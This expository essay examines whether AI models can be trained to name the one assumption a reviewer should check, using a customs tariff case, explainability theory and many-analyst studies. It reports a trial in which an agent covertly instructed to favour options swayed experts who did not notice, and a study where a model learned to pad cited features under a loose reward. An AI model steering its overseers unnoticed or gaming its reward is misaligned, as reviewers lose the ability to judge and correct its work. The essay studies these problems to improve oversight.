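# Training models to name the one assumption a human reviewer should check

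## What does it mean for a model to name the assumption a reviewer should check?

AI models now produce outputs such as customs classifications, risk analyses, forecasts and code faster than people can check them. The reviewer, the person who must accept, correct or reject a model's output, often has time to examine only a small part of it. One proposal is to train the model to state, along with its output, the one assumption its conclusion depends on, so that the reviewer can start there. An assumption is a statement of fact, definition or method that the output relies on, whether or not the output states it.

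### A customs dispute about the X-Men

In 1994 the company Toy Biz imported plastic Marvel action figures from China. The US Customs Service classified them as dolls, which were taxed at 12% of their value. Toy Biz wanted them classified as toys, which were taxed at 6.8%. The tariff schedule's doll category covered "dolls representing only human beings", while its toy category covered toys representing "animals or non-human creatures", such as robots and monsters.

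Judge Barzilay (2003), in *Toy Biz, Inc. v. United States*, ruled that the figures were toys rather than dolls. By then nobody disputed what the figures looked like. Wolverine, for example, had a human head, arms and legs, and long claws coming out of his hands. The two sides disagreed about the words "representing only human beings" in the doll heading. Customs listed the figures' human features and argued that a few claws or robotic eyes were not nearly enough to make them something else. Barzilay read "only" as "exclusively" and "representing" as more than "resembling", partly because the official notes to the toy heading already covered non-human creatures with mostly human bodies. On that reading, even one non-human feature kept a figure out of the doll heading.

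In an earlier round of the case, *Toy Biz, Inc. v. United States* (2000), the U.S. Court of International Trade ruled for neither side because the parties still disagreed about material facts. Once they had settled those facts, the classification of the figures depended on the reading of a phrase.

Suppose a model had done the Customs Service's work and reached the same answer, dolls at 12%. A full explanation would run roughly like this:

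1. Classification begins with the wording of the tariff headings.
2. There is one heading for wheeled toys that children ride, one for dolls, and one for all other toys. The figures have no wheels, so the doll heading comes next.
3. Courts have long read "doll" broadly. In 1989 an appeals court agreed that G.I. Joe figures were dolls.
4. The figures have human heads, faces, arms and torsos, and their few claws and robotic parts do not change what they represent.
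5. They stand no more than 33 cm tall, which settles the subheading and the 12% rate.
6. The toy weapons in the package are accessories and follow the figures. The trading cards are printed matter, at 0.4%.

A pointer, the model's statement of which assumption the reviewer should check, would be much shorter:

> This classification assumes that a figure with a mostly human body still "represents only a human being" when it has claws or robotic parts. The reviewer can check this reading against the notes to the toy heading. If it is wrong, the figures are toys and the rate is 6.8%.

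Only the first sentence is strictly the pointer. The other two give the reviewer a place to look and a reason to check. The exact wording matters because "This assumes the figures are human" would send the reviewer to inspect the figures, which everyone agreed about.

The assumption in that first sentence is the decisive assumption, meaning the one most worth checking among those that would change the conclusion if false. The height of the figures is also an assumption that could change the conclusion, since taller dolls would fall outside the subheading. But the figures were mostly five or ten inches tall, and measuring them would have settled any doubt, so the reading of the doll heading is clearly more worth checking.

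How useful a pointer is depends on the review budget, the time or number of checks a reviewer has for one output. In an experiment reported in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer standing in for a person checked a short brief on three companies' quarterly results and could look up one line of a financial statement at a time. Nine lookups covered every line and caught every error the experimenters had planted, so a reviewer with nine lookups has no use for a pointer. With only one lookup, whether the reviewer checks the right line depends on the pointer.

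Researchers also allocate limited review time by choosing among outputs. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes a system that filters out invalid mathematical solutions so that experts spend their time on the promising ones. A pointer to an assumption is used later, once the reviewer has an output to check.

### Confidence scores, explanations, lists and questions

A confidence score for the customs classification, such as "85% sure", can at best help the reviewer decide whether to worry. It doesn't show where to look, and it can mislead. In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) asked models from four open-weight families how confident they were in their answers, including answers to questions about invented syndromes and conference talks that never took place. A useful score should usually be higher for a correct answer than for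 a wrong one. When a correct answer and a wrong answer were paired at random, the correct one had the higher score only about 28 to 36% of the time, worse than a coin flip. Stronger models are now in use, so the size of the effect may not carry over to them. Even a perfect score would leave the reviewer with 32 pages to read, the length of Barzilay's opinion.

A full explanation, by contrast, contains the decisive assumption but rarely marks it. In the six steps above, the assumption is in the second half of step 4, where it looks like one more observation about the figures' bodies. A hurried reviewer could agree that Wolverine has arms and a face without noticing that the sentence also makes a claim about the law.

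Listing every assumption comes closer to naming the one a reviewer should check. *AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) prompted models to report every design choice in their code that the user had not asked for. Its benchmark contains 676 such assumptions across 180 programming tasks, or 3.8 per task. In one task, a login system, the model's code stored passwords with MD5, an obsolete method, and also made unrequested choices about the format of session tokens, how to handle failed logins, where to keep sessions and how to search them. All five belong on the list, but a security reviewer would want to see the MD5 choice first and could leave most of the others for later. Wu's tool labels each assumption by severity, so sorting the list and keeping only the top item would give the reviewer a single assumption to check, though the hard part is ranking the right one first.

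Clarifying questions differ from pointers mainly in timing. A model that asks "Should figures with claws count as human?" before it starts is asking the user to fill a gap. That works when the user knows the answer, as with a preferred file format. An importer's clerk would not have known the answer to the claws question, which the court took years to settle. Wu draws a related distinction between questions asked up front, which are about what might matter, and stated assumptions, which record what the model decided. A pointer belongs with the stated assumptions because it comes with finished work and concerns a choice the model has already made.

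### Oversight, contestability and selective explanation

Scalable oversight is the search for ways for people or weaker models to supervise more capable models. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) discusses three families of such methods. In critique, a model writes out the flaws it finds in an answer. In debate, two models argue in front of a judge, a human or weaker model who decides which answer is right. In prover-verifier games, a strong model has to produce solutions that a weaker one can check. A pointer would be similar to all three but take less effort. The paper also notes that most experiments count only whether the judge's verdict was right, though a judge can reject a bad solution for a bad reason. One of its test sets consists of arguments that reach the right verdict on a computer program but are wrong about its actual errors. The same problem applies to pointers,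 because a reviewer who rejected the doll classification because 12% seemed high would have been right by luck, and the pointer would deserve no credit.

A decision is contestable if reviewers, or the people it affects, can challenge its grounds and get it changed. Toy Biz's duty bill was contestable. The company challenged the reading of one phrase and won, and Kidscreen's *Quick Hits* (2003) reported that it would get compensation after a six-year court battle. People need to know the grounds for a decision to challenge them, which is one reason some laws require officials to give reasons. Software can also give people a way to challenge grounds. In *ABDA-NL* (2026), a tool for exploring formal arguments, a user can describe a new fact, assumption or rule in plain English. A language model translates it into formal notation, and a program then checks the translation. A pointer to an assumption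 offers less, because it shows a challenger what to dispute but somebody still needs the power to change the decision.

Selective explanation means showing only some of the reasons behind an output, chosen for the person who reads it. A doctor does this by mentioning a patient's blood pressure and skipping the rest of the chart. A pointer is the extreme case because it gives only one item. This makes it short enough to use, but the reader cannot see what the model left out. The reader also cannot tell from the pointer alone whether it is faithful, meaning that the item it gives actually determined the output.

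### The nearest trained methods

As of December 2026, no published method seems to train a model on exactly this task. Searches of preprints from mid-2025 onwards turned up none, though they could have missed work that exists only in a company's product or on a forum. Three related methods come fairly close.

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, trained models to name the single word in a text that mattered most to their own classification of it. If the model calls "I hate waking up early" negative, for example, the word is "hate". To test an answer, the researchers blacked out the named word and checked whether the classification flipped. When the smaller of their two models judged sentiment, it flipped 12% of the time before training and 30% after, so the trained model's answers still failed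 the test about 70% of the time.

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, added a word or phrase to a question. They rewarded the model for mentioning the addition when it had changed the answer, and for not mentioning it when it hadn't. The correlation between the addition's influence on the answer and the model's mention of it rose from near zero to as much as 0.664.

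*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) studies access rules that allow or block a request, where a program can compute exactly which features of the request decided the ruling. Training raised a model's score for citing the right features from 0.731 to 0.871, out of 1, on rule sets it had never seen. With a looser reward that did not penalise extra items, the model learned to cite unnecessary features, in one case listing eight when three decided the ruling. Anyone training a model to name one assumption will therefore have to make sure that the reward does not favour longer lists.

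In all three studies, the explanation is supposed to identify part of the input. But the decisive assumption in the X-Men case is an interpretation of a phrase, and it doesn't correspond to any word a researcher could black out. None of the three studies tested whether the explanations helped human reviewers catch errors.

### Three separate claims

The idea of having a model name one assumption for a reviewer to check is inferred from related results. It works only if one assumption is decisive, the model can identify it, and the reviewer can use that information. Any one of these conditions can fail even if the other two hold. If each held 80% of the time, independently of the others, all three would hold only about half the time.

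Toy Biz's shipments show how the claim that one assumption is decisive can fail. They also included Jumpsie, a doll sold with a toy trampoline, and the dispute there was whether the doll gave the package its essential character. Another dispute was whether the trading cards counted as accessories. Naming only one assumption for the whole case would have left out two of the three disputes.

It is uncertain whether models can identify the assumption, and some early results are poor. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) had a model forecast the same events many times. They defined a crux as a question on which the forecasts disagree and whose answer might have changed the conclusion, then asked the model to predict its cruxes. For 59 college basketball games, they grouped similar cruxes and found that 13.4% of the groups contained both predicted and actual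 ones, compared with 39.2% when the "predicted" and "actual" labels were shuffled at random. When cruxes were drawn from one finished forecast instead, the result was much closer to the shuffled figure. This is mildly encouraging, because a model would also name the assumption for a reviewer after finishing its work.

However, not every decisive assumption is a crux in this sense. If a model misreads the doll heading the same way on every attempt, its attempts don't differ on that point, so the method doesn't detect a crux.

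*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) scored models on proposing questions whose answers would shift the odds in a prediction market. The best model's questions provided 0.016 bits of information on average, compared with 0.007 for a moment picked at random and 0.129 for the best moment in hindsight. More encouragingly, *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models are better at editing an input so that their own answer flips, with a gain of 12 percentage points for each doubling in size.

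The claim about reviewers has the least evidence. Dai and colleagues found that good cruxes improved other forecasters' predictions, cutting a standard measure of error from 0.198 to 0.176 in the best case, but those forecasters were models that received each crux with its answer. A human reviewer gets only the question and may lack the knowledge or time to answer it. A reviewer may also take the pointer as a sign of careful work and approve a wrong output without checking it, which is a form of over-reliance. Reber and colleagues say a human study would be needed to find out whether cruxes help people make better forecasts.

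## When does an output really rest on one assumption?

The intervention test shows whether a conclusion depends on an assumption. The reviewer negates that assumption, holds the others fixed, and works the output through again to see whether the conclusion changes. In the customs case, if "representing only human beings" does not cover a figure with claws, then with all other facts unchanged, the figures move to the toy heading and the duty falls from 12% to 6.8%. If instead the trading cards are accessories rather than printed matter, the duty on the cards changes, but the figures are still classified as dolls.

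Negating an assumption often leaves open what should replace it. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 AI agents the same ten years of trading records for a large US stock fund and asked, among other things, whether trading volume had grown. Agents that measured volume in dollars typically found growth of 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares typically found a fall of 4.6%. Both measures are ordinary, and they diverge because the share price rose. A reviewer would learn very little from "volume is not measured in dollars" until somebody proposed counting shares instead. In practice the test compares an assumption with a particular alternative, so a good pointer should make that alternative clear.

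The test applies to the argument as the output presents it. Identifying which reasoning steps inside the model produced the answer is a separate problem, and is part of the question of whether models can tell what their output depends on.

### What a check is worth

Most outputs have several assumptions that pass the intervention test, and the pointer should name the one most worth checking. A simple formula gives the value of a check:

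value = (chance the assumption is false) × (loss if the error stands) × (chance the reviewer detects it) − (cost of checking)

The two duty rates differ by 5.2 percentage points, so a wrong classification costs somebody $52,000 on a $1 million shipment of figures. The other numbers here are invented for illustration. The classification could change if any of the three assumptions were false.

| Assumption | Chance false | Chance of detection | Cost of check | Value of check |
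|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification starts from the wording of the headings | 0.01% | 100% | $50 | −$45 |
| A figure with claws still represents "only" a human being | 30% | 60% | $500 | $8,860 |
| The figures in the sealed cartons match the samples | 5% | 1% | $50 | −$24 |

The assumption about wording is in one sense the most decisive of the three, because the whole classification fails if it is false. But every customs lawyer knows it's true, so checking it wastes time. The assumption about the cartons has a real chance of being false, but a reviewer at a desk has almost no way to check it. It would be worth sending to someone at the port who could open a carton. If that person always noticed a mismatch and the inspection cost $300, the value would be $2,300. So the best assumption to name depends on who is reading the pointer.

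The formula leaves out the harm a check can do. A reviewer may wrongly decide that a sound assumption is false and change the output accordingly. For a reviewer who does this often, the formula needs another term for the expected harm from those mistakes.

The chance that an assumption is false is probably the hardest number to estimate. In experiments by Mason and Anand, the model's stated confidence tended to be higher when its answers were wrong. They got a better signal by measuring how evenly the model spread its probabilities over possible next words. That measure ranked answers correctly in about 76% of pairs, while no combination of text features they tried did better than 70%. These results are for whole answers, though, and someone would still have to show that the measure works for a single assumption within an answer.

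### One weak assumption, or twenty fairly safe ones

Suppose an output is right if and only if five assumptions all hold. Their chances of being false are 10, 4, 3, 2 and 1%, and the errors are independent. All five hold with probability 0.90 × 0.96 × 0.97 × 0.98 × 0.99, or about 0.813, so the output is wrong 18.7% of the time. A perfect check of the first assumption, one that always finds and fixes an error, replaces the 0.90 with 1. The output is then wrong 9.7% of the time, so this single check removes nearly half the errors.

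Much of that gain depends on choosing the right assumption. A perfect check of the 1% assumption would leave the output wrong 17.9% of the time, and a perfect check of one picked at random would leave it wrong 15.2% of the time on average. The reviewer's skill matters about as much. If the reviewer is pointed to the 10% assumption but catches only half of its errors, the output is still wrong 14.2% of the time, barely better than with a perfect check of a random one.

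Now suppose a second output needs twenty assumptions, each with a 1% chance of being false. It is wrong 18.2% of the time, almost the same as the first. But one perfect check cuts that only to 17.4%, whichever assumption the reviewer picks. The reviewer would need ten checks to cut it to 9.6%, about where one check brought the first output.

A model trained always to name one assumption would do so in both cases, and the two pointers might look equally helpful. The reviewer of the second output could not tell that the pointer covers only a twentieth of the problem. It would be better to let the model report that no single assumption stands out, or to have it estimate how much of the risk the named assumption carries. The same problem can arise in debates between models, where an error can be spread so thinly across an argument that no single step looks wrong.

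Treating the assumptions as independent is a simplification. A model that misunderstood the notes to the tariff schedule could get both the doll heading and the rule on accessories wrong for the same reason. One check may then help more than it would if the assumptions were independent, because a reviewer who finds one error has reason to look for the other.

### Assumptions that back each other up

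The court's conclusion that the figures are toys is different because, on Barzilay's reading, one non-human feature is enough to keep a figure out of the doll heading. A figure with claws and robotic eyes would still be a toy if only one of those features turned out to be human. So neither the assumption that the claws are non-human nor the assumption that the eyes are passes the intervention test, even though the conclusion needs at least one of them.

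Redundancy of this sort usually helps the reviewer. If each ground has a 10% chance of being false and the errors are independent, both are false only 1% of the time. The errors are not independent when the grounds share a source. If the model took both features from one catalogue photograph of the wrong figure, both grounds fail together, and the reviewer should check the photograph.

Formal explainability, the branch of computer science that proves which parts of an input guarantee a program's decision, describes this precisely. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018) defines an explanation as a set of features that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are, and that would no longer do so if any feature were removed from the set. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) calls such a set a sufficient reason. The clawed, robotic-eyed figure has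 two sufficient reasons. One combines the reading of "only" with the claws, and the other combines it with the eyes. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) gives an example with the same structure, in which one feature is essential and either of two others is enough to complete the set.

An assumption that is simply true or false passes the intervention test exactly when it belongs to every sufficient reason. If some sufficient reason leaves it out, that set guarantees the conclusion without it, so negating the assumption changes nothing. Conversely, if negating it changes nothing, the other assumptions together guarantee the conclusion, so some or all of them form a sufficient reason that leaves it out. In this example, the reading of "only" is the one assumption that appears in both sets, so it is the one to name.

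*On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) reserves the term "minimal sufficient reason" for the shortest of these sets. Its length is the smallest number of assumptions a reviewer would have to confirm to be sure of the conclusion. If it has twelve members, a reviewer who confirms one still has eleven to check, however well the model chose it.

These definitions are more useful for thinking about assumptions than for checking written analyses. A decision can have exponentially many sufficient reasons, as *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020) points out, and *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021) reports the criticism that even one can be too large to understand. A decision about text may have no sufficient reason at all. Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations*, give the example of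 the one-word review "great". It is positive, but the word also occurs in "not great", so even the complete review does not guarantee the label. They found conflicts of this kind in nine of the ten text, protein and molecule datasets they examined.

Assumptions can also interact, so that a reviewer who changes them one at a time finds nothing wrong. In a second experiment, Gao and Xiao had AI agents rerun ten published studies from a management journal while varying choices on which reasonable analysts might differ. One study had reported a statistically significant effect, meaning a p-value below 0.05. The effect stayed significant when the agents switched to a significance test better suited to a small number of groups (p = 0.033), and also when they fixed a problem in the sample but kept a conventional test (p between 0.020 and 0.047). When they made both changes, the p-value rose to between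 0.051 and 0.098, and the effect was no longer significant.

Gao and Xiao deal with this by running a grid of combinations, which amounts to repeating the intervention test under many different settings of the other choices. For each choice, they compare how often the published conclusion survives under one option and under another, and call the gap the invalidation rate. In one paper, the conclusion survived in 58% of the combinations that used the published definition of the outcome and in 2% of those that used an alternative, a gap of 56 points. Among the eight papers where the conclusion survived in at least one combination, the most influential choice changed the survival rate by 15 to 93 points. The procedure cost a median of $56 per paper.

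### Many AI analysts, one dataset

To see how often real analyses depend on one choice, researchers have given the same data to many analysts and compared the results. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, did this with AI agents on three questions:

- whether soccer referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players
- whether AI assistance made programmers slower in a randomised trial
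- whether people who watch more television news hold policy views closer to their stated ideology

The researchers used four models and five sets of instructions, which ranged from calling the hypothesis implausible to demanding the strongest possible evidence for it. Each agent chose its own methods, but the researchers fixed the exact quantity to estimate. One of the four models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, also audited all 4,946 analyses for invented results and invalid methods, and 3,303 passed.

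The conclusions still varied widely, and on the television question the estimates that passed the audit ranged from negative to positive. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed between the most sceptical and the most confirmation-seeking instructions by 34 percentage points on the television question and 66 on the programming question. These gaps overstate what an ordinary user would see, because the confirmation-seeking agents were told to hunt for a result. The gap between agents told that the hypothesis was plausible and agents told that it was implausible was modest.

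Bertran and colleagues trace the spread to identifiable choices. On the television question, the analyses differed in the number of control variables, the regression method, how survey years were pooled and how standard errors, which measure how uncertain an estimate is, were calculated. In the programming trial, the strongly confirmation-seeking agents removed outliers much more often. The referee analyses differed mainly in their standard errors. Sceptical agents often grouped the data by player to allow for the same player appearing many times, while the strongly confirmation-seeking ones used less cautious methods. But Bertran and colleagues don't measure how much of the spread each choice accounts for.

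In *ForkSCOPE*, Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) later did so for 204 of the soccer analyses, all by one model. They fitted a statistical model that predicted each analysis's verdict from 36 choices, then divided credit for the prediction among those choices. The method for standard errors scored 0.115, nearly three times the next-highest score of 0.041. A clear candidate for a pointer is therefore "This verdict treats repeated records of the same player as independent evidence." However, all 36 choices together predicted only 29% of the variation in verdicts when tested on analyses left out of the fitting, and 8% of the variation in estimated effect size. The agents also picked their own methods, so an agent that was cautious about standard errors may have been cautious elsewhere too, and the scores can't fully separate the two effects.

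Results were more mixed across the six questions in Gao and Xiao's trading data. For trading volume, the choice between dollars and shares explained 95% of the variation between agents. The top choice explained 88% on a second question, 62% on a third, and only 14 to 21% on the other three. A reviewer pointed to the top choice could have accounted for nearly all of the disagreement on two questions but rather little of it on three.

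The worst case for pointers comes from human researchers. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) asked 73 teams whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The answers ranged from large negative effects to large positive ones. The organisers recorded the teams' decisions in detail, but those decisions left about 95% of the variation unexplained. In *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, Engzell (2023) objects that the teams were testing several hypotheses, because the data contained six measures of policy support, from jobs to housing. Critics have made a similar point about the original soccer study, which had 29 human teams. *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease*, another many-analyst study, cites a re-analysis that found four different interpretations of the soccer question and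 attributed the spread in results to them.

If the critics are right, some of these disagreements rest on one unstated assumption about what the question means, and a pointer could expose it. Different readings of the question can't explain all the disagreements, though, because the agents in Bertran and colleagues' experiment disagreed even though they all had the same quantity to estimate.

Sometimes no choice matters much. *Same Data, Different Results*, from the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law, describes a project in which 457 human analysts re-examined 100 published studies, with five analysts on each study. For about a third of the studies, all five reached the original result, so none of the choices on which they differed was decisive. An output can also be wrong when every assumption is sound, because the data were an unlucky sample. *The Agentic Garden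 of Forking Paths* (2026) separates this uncertainty from the uncertainty that comes from choosing a method. Pointing a reviewer to a choice of method helps only with the second kind.

### Key assumptions checks in intelligence analysis

Intelligence analysts have tried to find decisive assumptions by hand for decades. In the 1990s Douglas MacEachin, then head of analysis at the CIA, promoted "linchpin analysis", which required analysts to state the assumptions their argument depended on. The US government's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009) describes a group exercise called a key assumptions check. The analysts write down their judgement, list the premises behind it, ask why each must be true and what would make it false, and keep only those that must be true for the judgement to hold. The manual's example is the 2002 sniper attacks around Washington. Early assumptions included that the sniper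 was white, acted alone and used a white van, but the snipers were two Black males in a blue car.

The exercise partly overlaps with the intervention test and the first factor in the formula, since the analysts ask whether the judgement needs a premise and how likely the premise is to be false. They give less attention to whether anyone could detect the error and how much effort that would take. The exercise also produces a list for the people doing the analysis, whereas a pointer gives one assumption to someone who didn't take part in it.

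There is little evidence that the key assumptions check works. Artner, Girven and Bruce (2016), in a study for RAND, found that US intelligence agencies had not systematically evaluated whether structured techniques like this one improve analysis. In their small pilot, reports that used such techniques considered a wider range of outcomes, but this doesn't show that the reports were right more often. Experiments on the key assumptions check by itself are hard to find.

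When analysts list the key assumptions in their own work, they may leave out the ones that matter most. In Gao and Xiao's ten papers, the choices with the most power to overturn a conclusion mostly received little or no discussion in the published text, probably because they looked routine. When authors identified and defended an important choice, the reruns often supported them. In three papers, though, the authors wrote that a choice made no material difference, and the reruns showed that it did.

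AI systems can miss such choices too. When a second company's model repeated the whole procedure, its list for one paper left out a correction for trends that already differed between the groups. The paper's conclusion held 46% of the time on that list, but 10% of the time when every combination included the correction. In every such case Gao and Xiao observed, the missing item made the paper look more robust than it was. They recommend combining the lists of several models.

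## How do reviewers treat an assumption that a model puts in front of them?

When an AI agent states the choices an analysis depends on, even experienced analysts mostly accept the agent's position on them. The clearest evidence is a randomised trial that Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin describe in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, released the paper in October 2026. The trial tested the belief, described in Anthropic's accompanying post *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), that experts who hand their work to an agent still make the decisions that matter.

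### The trial with the farming cooperative

The participants were 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect. Each played the lead analyst for a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advisory service farms could choose to join. The cooperative's board wanted to know whether to extend the service to every farm or discontinue it. The board wanted to see a productivity gain of about 3 to 4%, according to *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Participants worked with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs code, and submitted an estimate, a confidence interval and a recommendation.

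Before they reached the recommendation they had to make four choices on which competent analysts could differ. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the options:

| Choice | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield relative to operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Compare their results, adjusting for other differences | Compare how much their results changed over time |
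| Which farms to assess | All members | Only farms enrolled in the service |
| How to weight the farms | By production | Equally |

For each choice and for the recommendation, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. An instruction hidden from participants told the agent to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its mind if the data clearly supported the other option.

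Across the four analytical choices, participants took the agent's side 86% of the time. A coin flip decided which side the agent favoured, so a participant who ignored the agent would have agreed with it 50% of the time on average, however strong their own preferences. Participants picked a given option roughly 86% of the time when the agent favoured it and 14% when it didn't, a difference of 72 percentage points.

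Participants who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial. That was 53 percentage points more often than when the agent agreed with them, so they must have switched roughly 7% of the time when it agreed.

The effect on the final recommendation was weaker. The agent's side raised the share of participants recommending a given policy by 17 points, but this was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). Herdağdelen and colleagues also tested whether the agent could get people to recommend a policy that contradicted their own estimate. The effect was 23 points, but it could easily be noise (p = 0.110).

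The recommendation depends on the earlier analytical choices. Suppose farms that take the advice spend more on fertiliser and grow more. Yield per hectare could then rise while yield relative to cost stayed flat, so an analyst who had accepted one measure or the other would have largely settled the recommendation. In an exploratory analysis, the sides assigned by coin flip on the analytical choices predicted 82% of the recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. A reviewer who questioned only the recommendation would therefore have missed the choices that shaped it, which supports naming an earlier assumption.

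### How the analysts explained their choices

Participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. KIberblick adds that nobody suspected the agent of having an assigned position, and that participants who followed the agent every time were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else.

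People are often unaware of this kind of influence even when no AI is involved. The Transmitter describes an older experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, but the listed price influenced their valuations as much as it did those of undergraduates. The students admitted this influence, while the agents largely denied it and attributed their valuations to the neighbourhood, the property's features and their own judgement.

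So to find out whether a reviewer checked an assumption independently, an organisation would have to vary what the model favours and see whether the reviewer's answer changes with it, as the trial did. It can't find this out by asking the reviewer to explain the decision.

Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not over-reliance in the usual sense of accepting a wrong output. Many participants probably had no opinion when they received the agent's argument, and adopting a reasonable argument from a competent colleague is an ordinary way to work. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or just went along.

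An agent with no assigned side picked the same five options in 91% of test runs. If a hundred analysts each followed it, most would reach the same answer for the same reason, but their agreement would look like independent confirmation. The researchers worry about this particularly in AI safety research, where people use AI systems to help judge whether AI systems are safe.

Using the agent also seems to have had benefits. 凤凰网 reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. But the researchers did not assign people to the group without AI at random, so some of the gap may come from differences between the groups. Even if the agent caused the whole gap, these flaws are a different kind of mistake. An agent can prevent coding errors and still make the judgement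 calls itself, and a reviewer who looks only for errors will miss that.

The results call for some caution. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. This barely weakens the evidence for a 72-point effect, but it is another reason not to rely on the borderline result for the recommendation. The study used only one task, with synthetic data. The participants knew the statistical methods but not the subject, and nearly a third had at most two years of professional experience in analysis. An agronomist with firm views on how to measure farm productivity might have been harder to sway. Within the group, though, participants with more experience, education or self-rated expertise were not reliably harder to sway, and neither were those who distrusted AI.

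### The choices were in plain sight

In the trial, seeing the choices did not by itself lead participants to form their own judgement. The agent raised the choices in conversation, gave reasons for its side, and left the participants to decide. Afterwards they could recall what they had decided. This weakens one argument for a pointer, which is that reviewers go wrong because the decisive assumption is buried in the output.

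The agent argued for one option, which a neutral pointer would not do. According to the researchers, its influence came from "making the case for only one option", and it seldom explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other. The X-Men pointer makes no case for the model's reading, so the 86% figure is probably higher than such a pointer would produce. We can't tell how much higher, because the trial had no group whose agent merely listed the choices.

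But even a neutral pointer accompanies finished work, so the reviewer reads it knowing that the model has already classified the figures as dolls. In 77% of decisions in the trial, the agent stated its side before the participant had taken one. With a pointer, the model's answer always comes first. KIberblick connects the result to anchoring, the tendency of a first number or proposal to pull later judgements towards it, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974.

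Participants also did little to seek out other views. In 39% of decisions, they neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

The researchers suggest several remedies. People could make the decision points visible during the work and state their own assumptions aloud. An agent could give the strongest argument for each option, or ask for the user's view before giving its own. Organisations could decide which choices need a person's independent judgement and set aside time for them, because otherwise a signature on a recommendation is weak evidence that anyone exercised that judgement. The trial tested none of these remedies. The first is the closest to a pointer, but the trial suggests that it won't be enough without one of the others. Turner would tell the agent to state each choice and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently, and would put that instruction in the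 file of standing instructions that many coding agents read at the start of a job.

### Showing what the other choice would have produced

Of the remedies, giving both sides has the most direct support. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) showed 48 novice analysts the results of AI-generated data analyses. One question was whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs, and the other was which capuchin monkeys win fights. The researchers chose these datasets because defensible analyses of them give answers ranging from negative to positive.

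Every participant used two displays, one for each question. One display showed a single analysis, which the researchers had chosen from the extreme high or low end of the range. The other showed three or nine analyses side by side, with a grid of the choices behind each analysis and its result. Participants stated their belief about the answer before and after seeing the analyses.

The main measure was the weight of advice, which is how far a person's belief moves towards the result they are shown, divided by how far it could have moved. Someone who starts at 10, sees a result of 30 and ends at 25 has moved 15 out of a possible 20, a weight of 0.75. Ignoring the result gives 0 and adopting it completely gives 1. When participants saw several analyses, they put 0.28 less weight on an extreme result (plausible range 0.15 to 0.41). Their final beliefs were also closer to the median of all nine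 analyses.

The single-analysis display is more relevant to pointers because it already listed the choices the agent had made, and clicking on one opened an explanation of what the agent did and why. So the participants who moved too far towards an extreme result had the decisive choices on the screen, but not the alternative or its result. When the researchers asked what they would try next, only six of the 48 named a specific variable or model to use instead. Another ten wanted to change the variables or the model but didn't say to what.

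This fits the earlier point that a good pointer should make the alternative clear. Ideally, it would also give the result under that alternative, though someone has to run that analysis first.

However, the experiment doesn't quite show that people judged more independently. A display of several results gives people a median to settle on, and five participants reported doing so. Participants may have exchanged one anchor for a better one. The researchers also excluded extreme values of the weight of advice, which they hadn't planned when they registered the study.

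Participants spent 138 seconds longer on the display with several analyses and rated the material as harder. Going from three analyses to nine seemed to add less than going from one to three, but the comparison involved few people and its results are uncertain. Two thirds of participants preferred seeing several analyses. One of them wanted the AI to mark the combination it recommended but keep the others visible in case of disagreement.

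Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, tried a lighter version with 16 employees of a large technology company. Their tool, Sidecar, sits beside an agent while it works, lists decisions the agent has made without instructions, and suggests other directions. Participants used it while building small web tools or generating short videos. On a seven-point scale, the median rating for considering alternatives they would not have thought of rose from 4 to 6. The rating for mental demand also rose, from 2.5 to 5.

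Six of the 16 found an unwanted decision while the agent was still running. One of them noticed what kind of game the agent was building and changed course. Without Sidecar, the same person had understood the agent's plan only on seeing the finished screen. Naming an assumption early could save work in the same way, though the reviewers in the customs case would have received only a completed classification.

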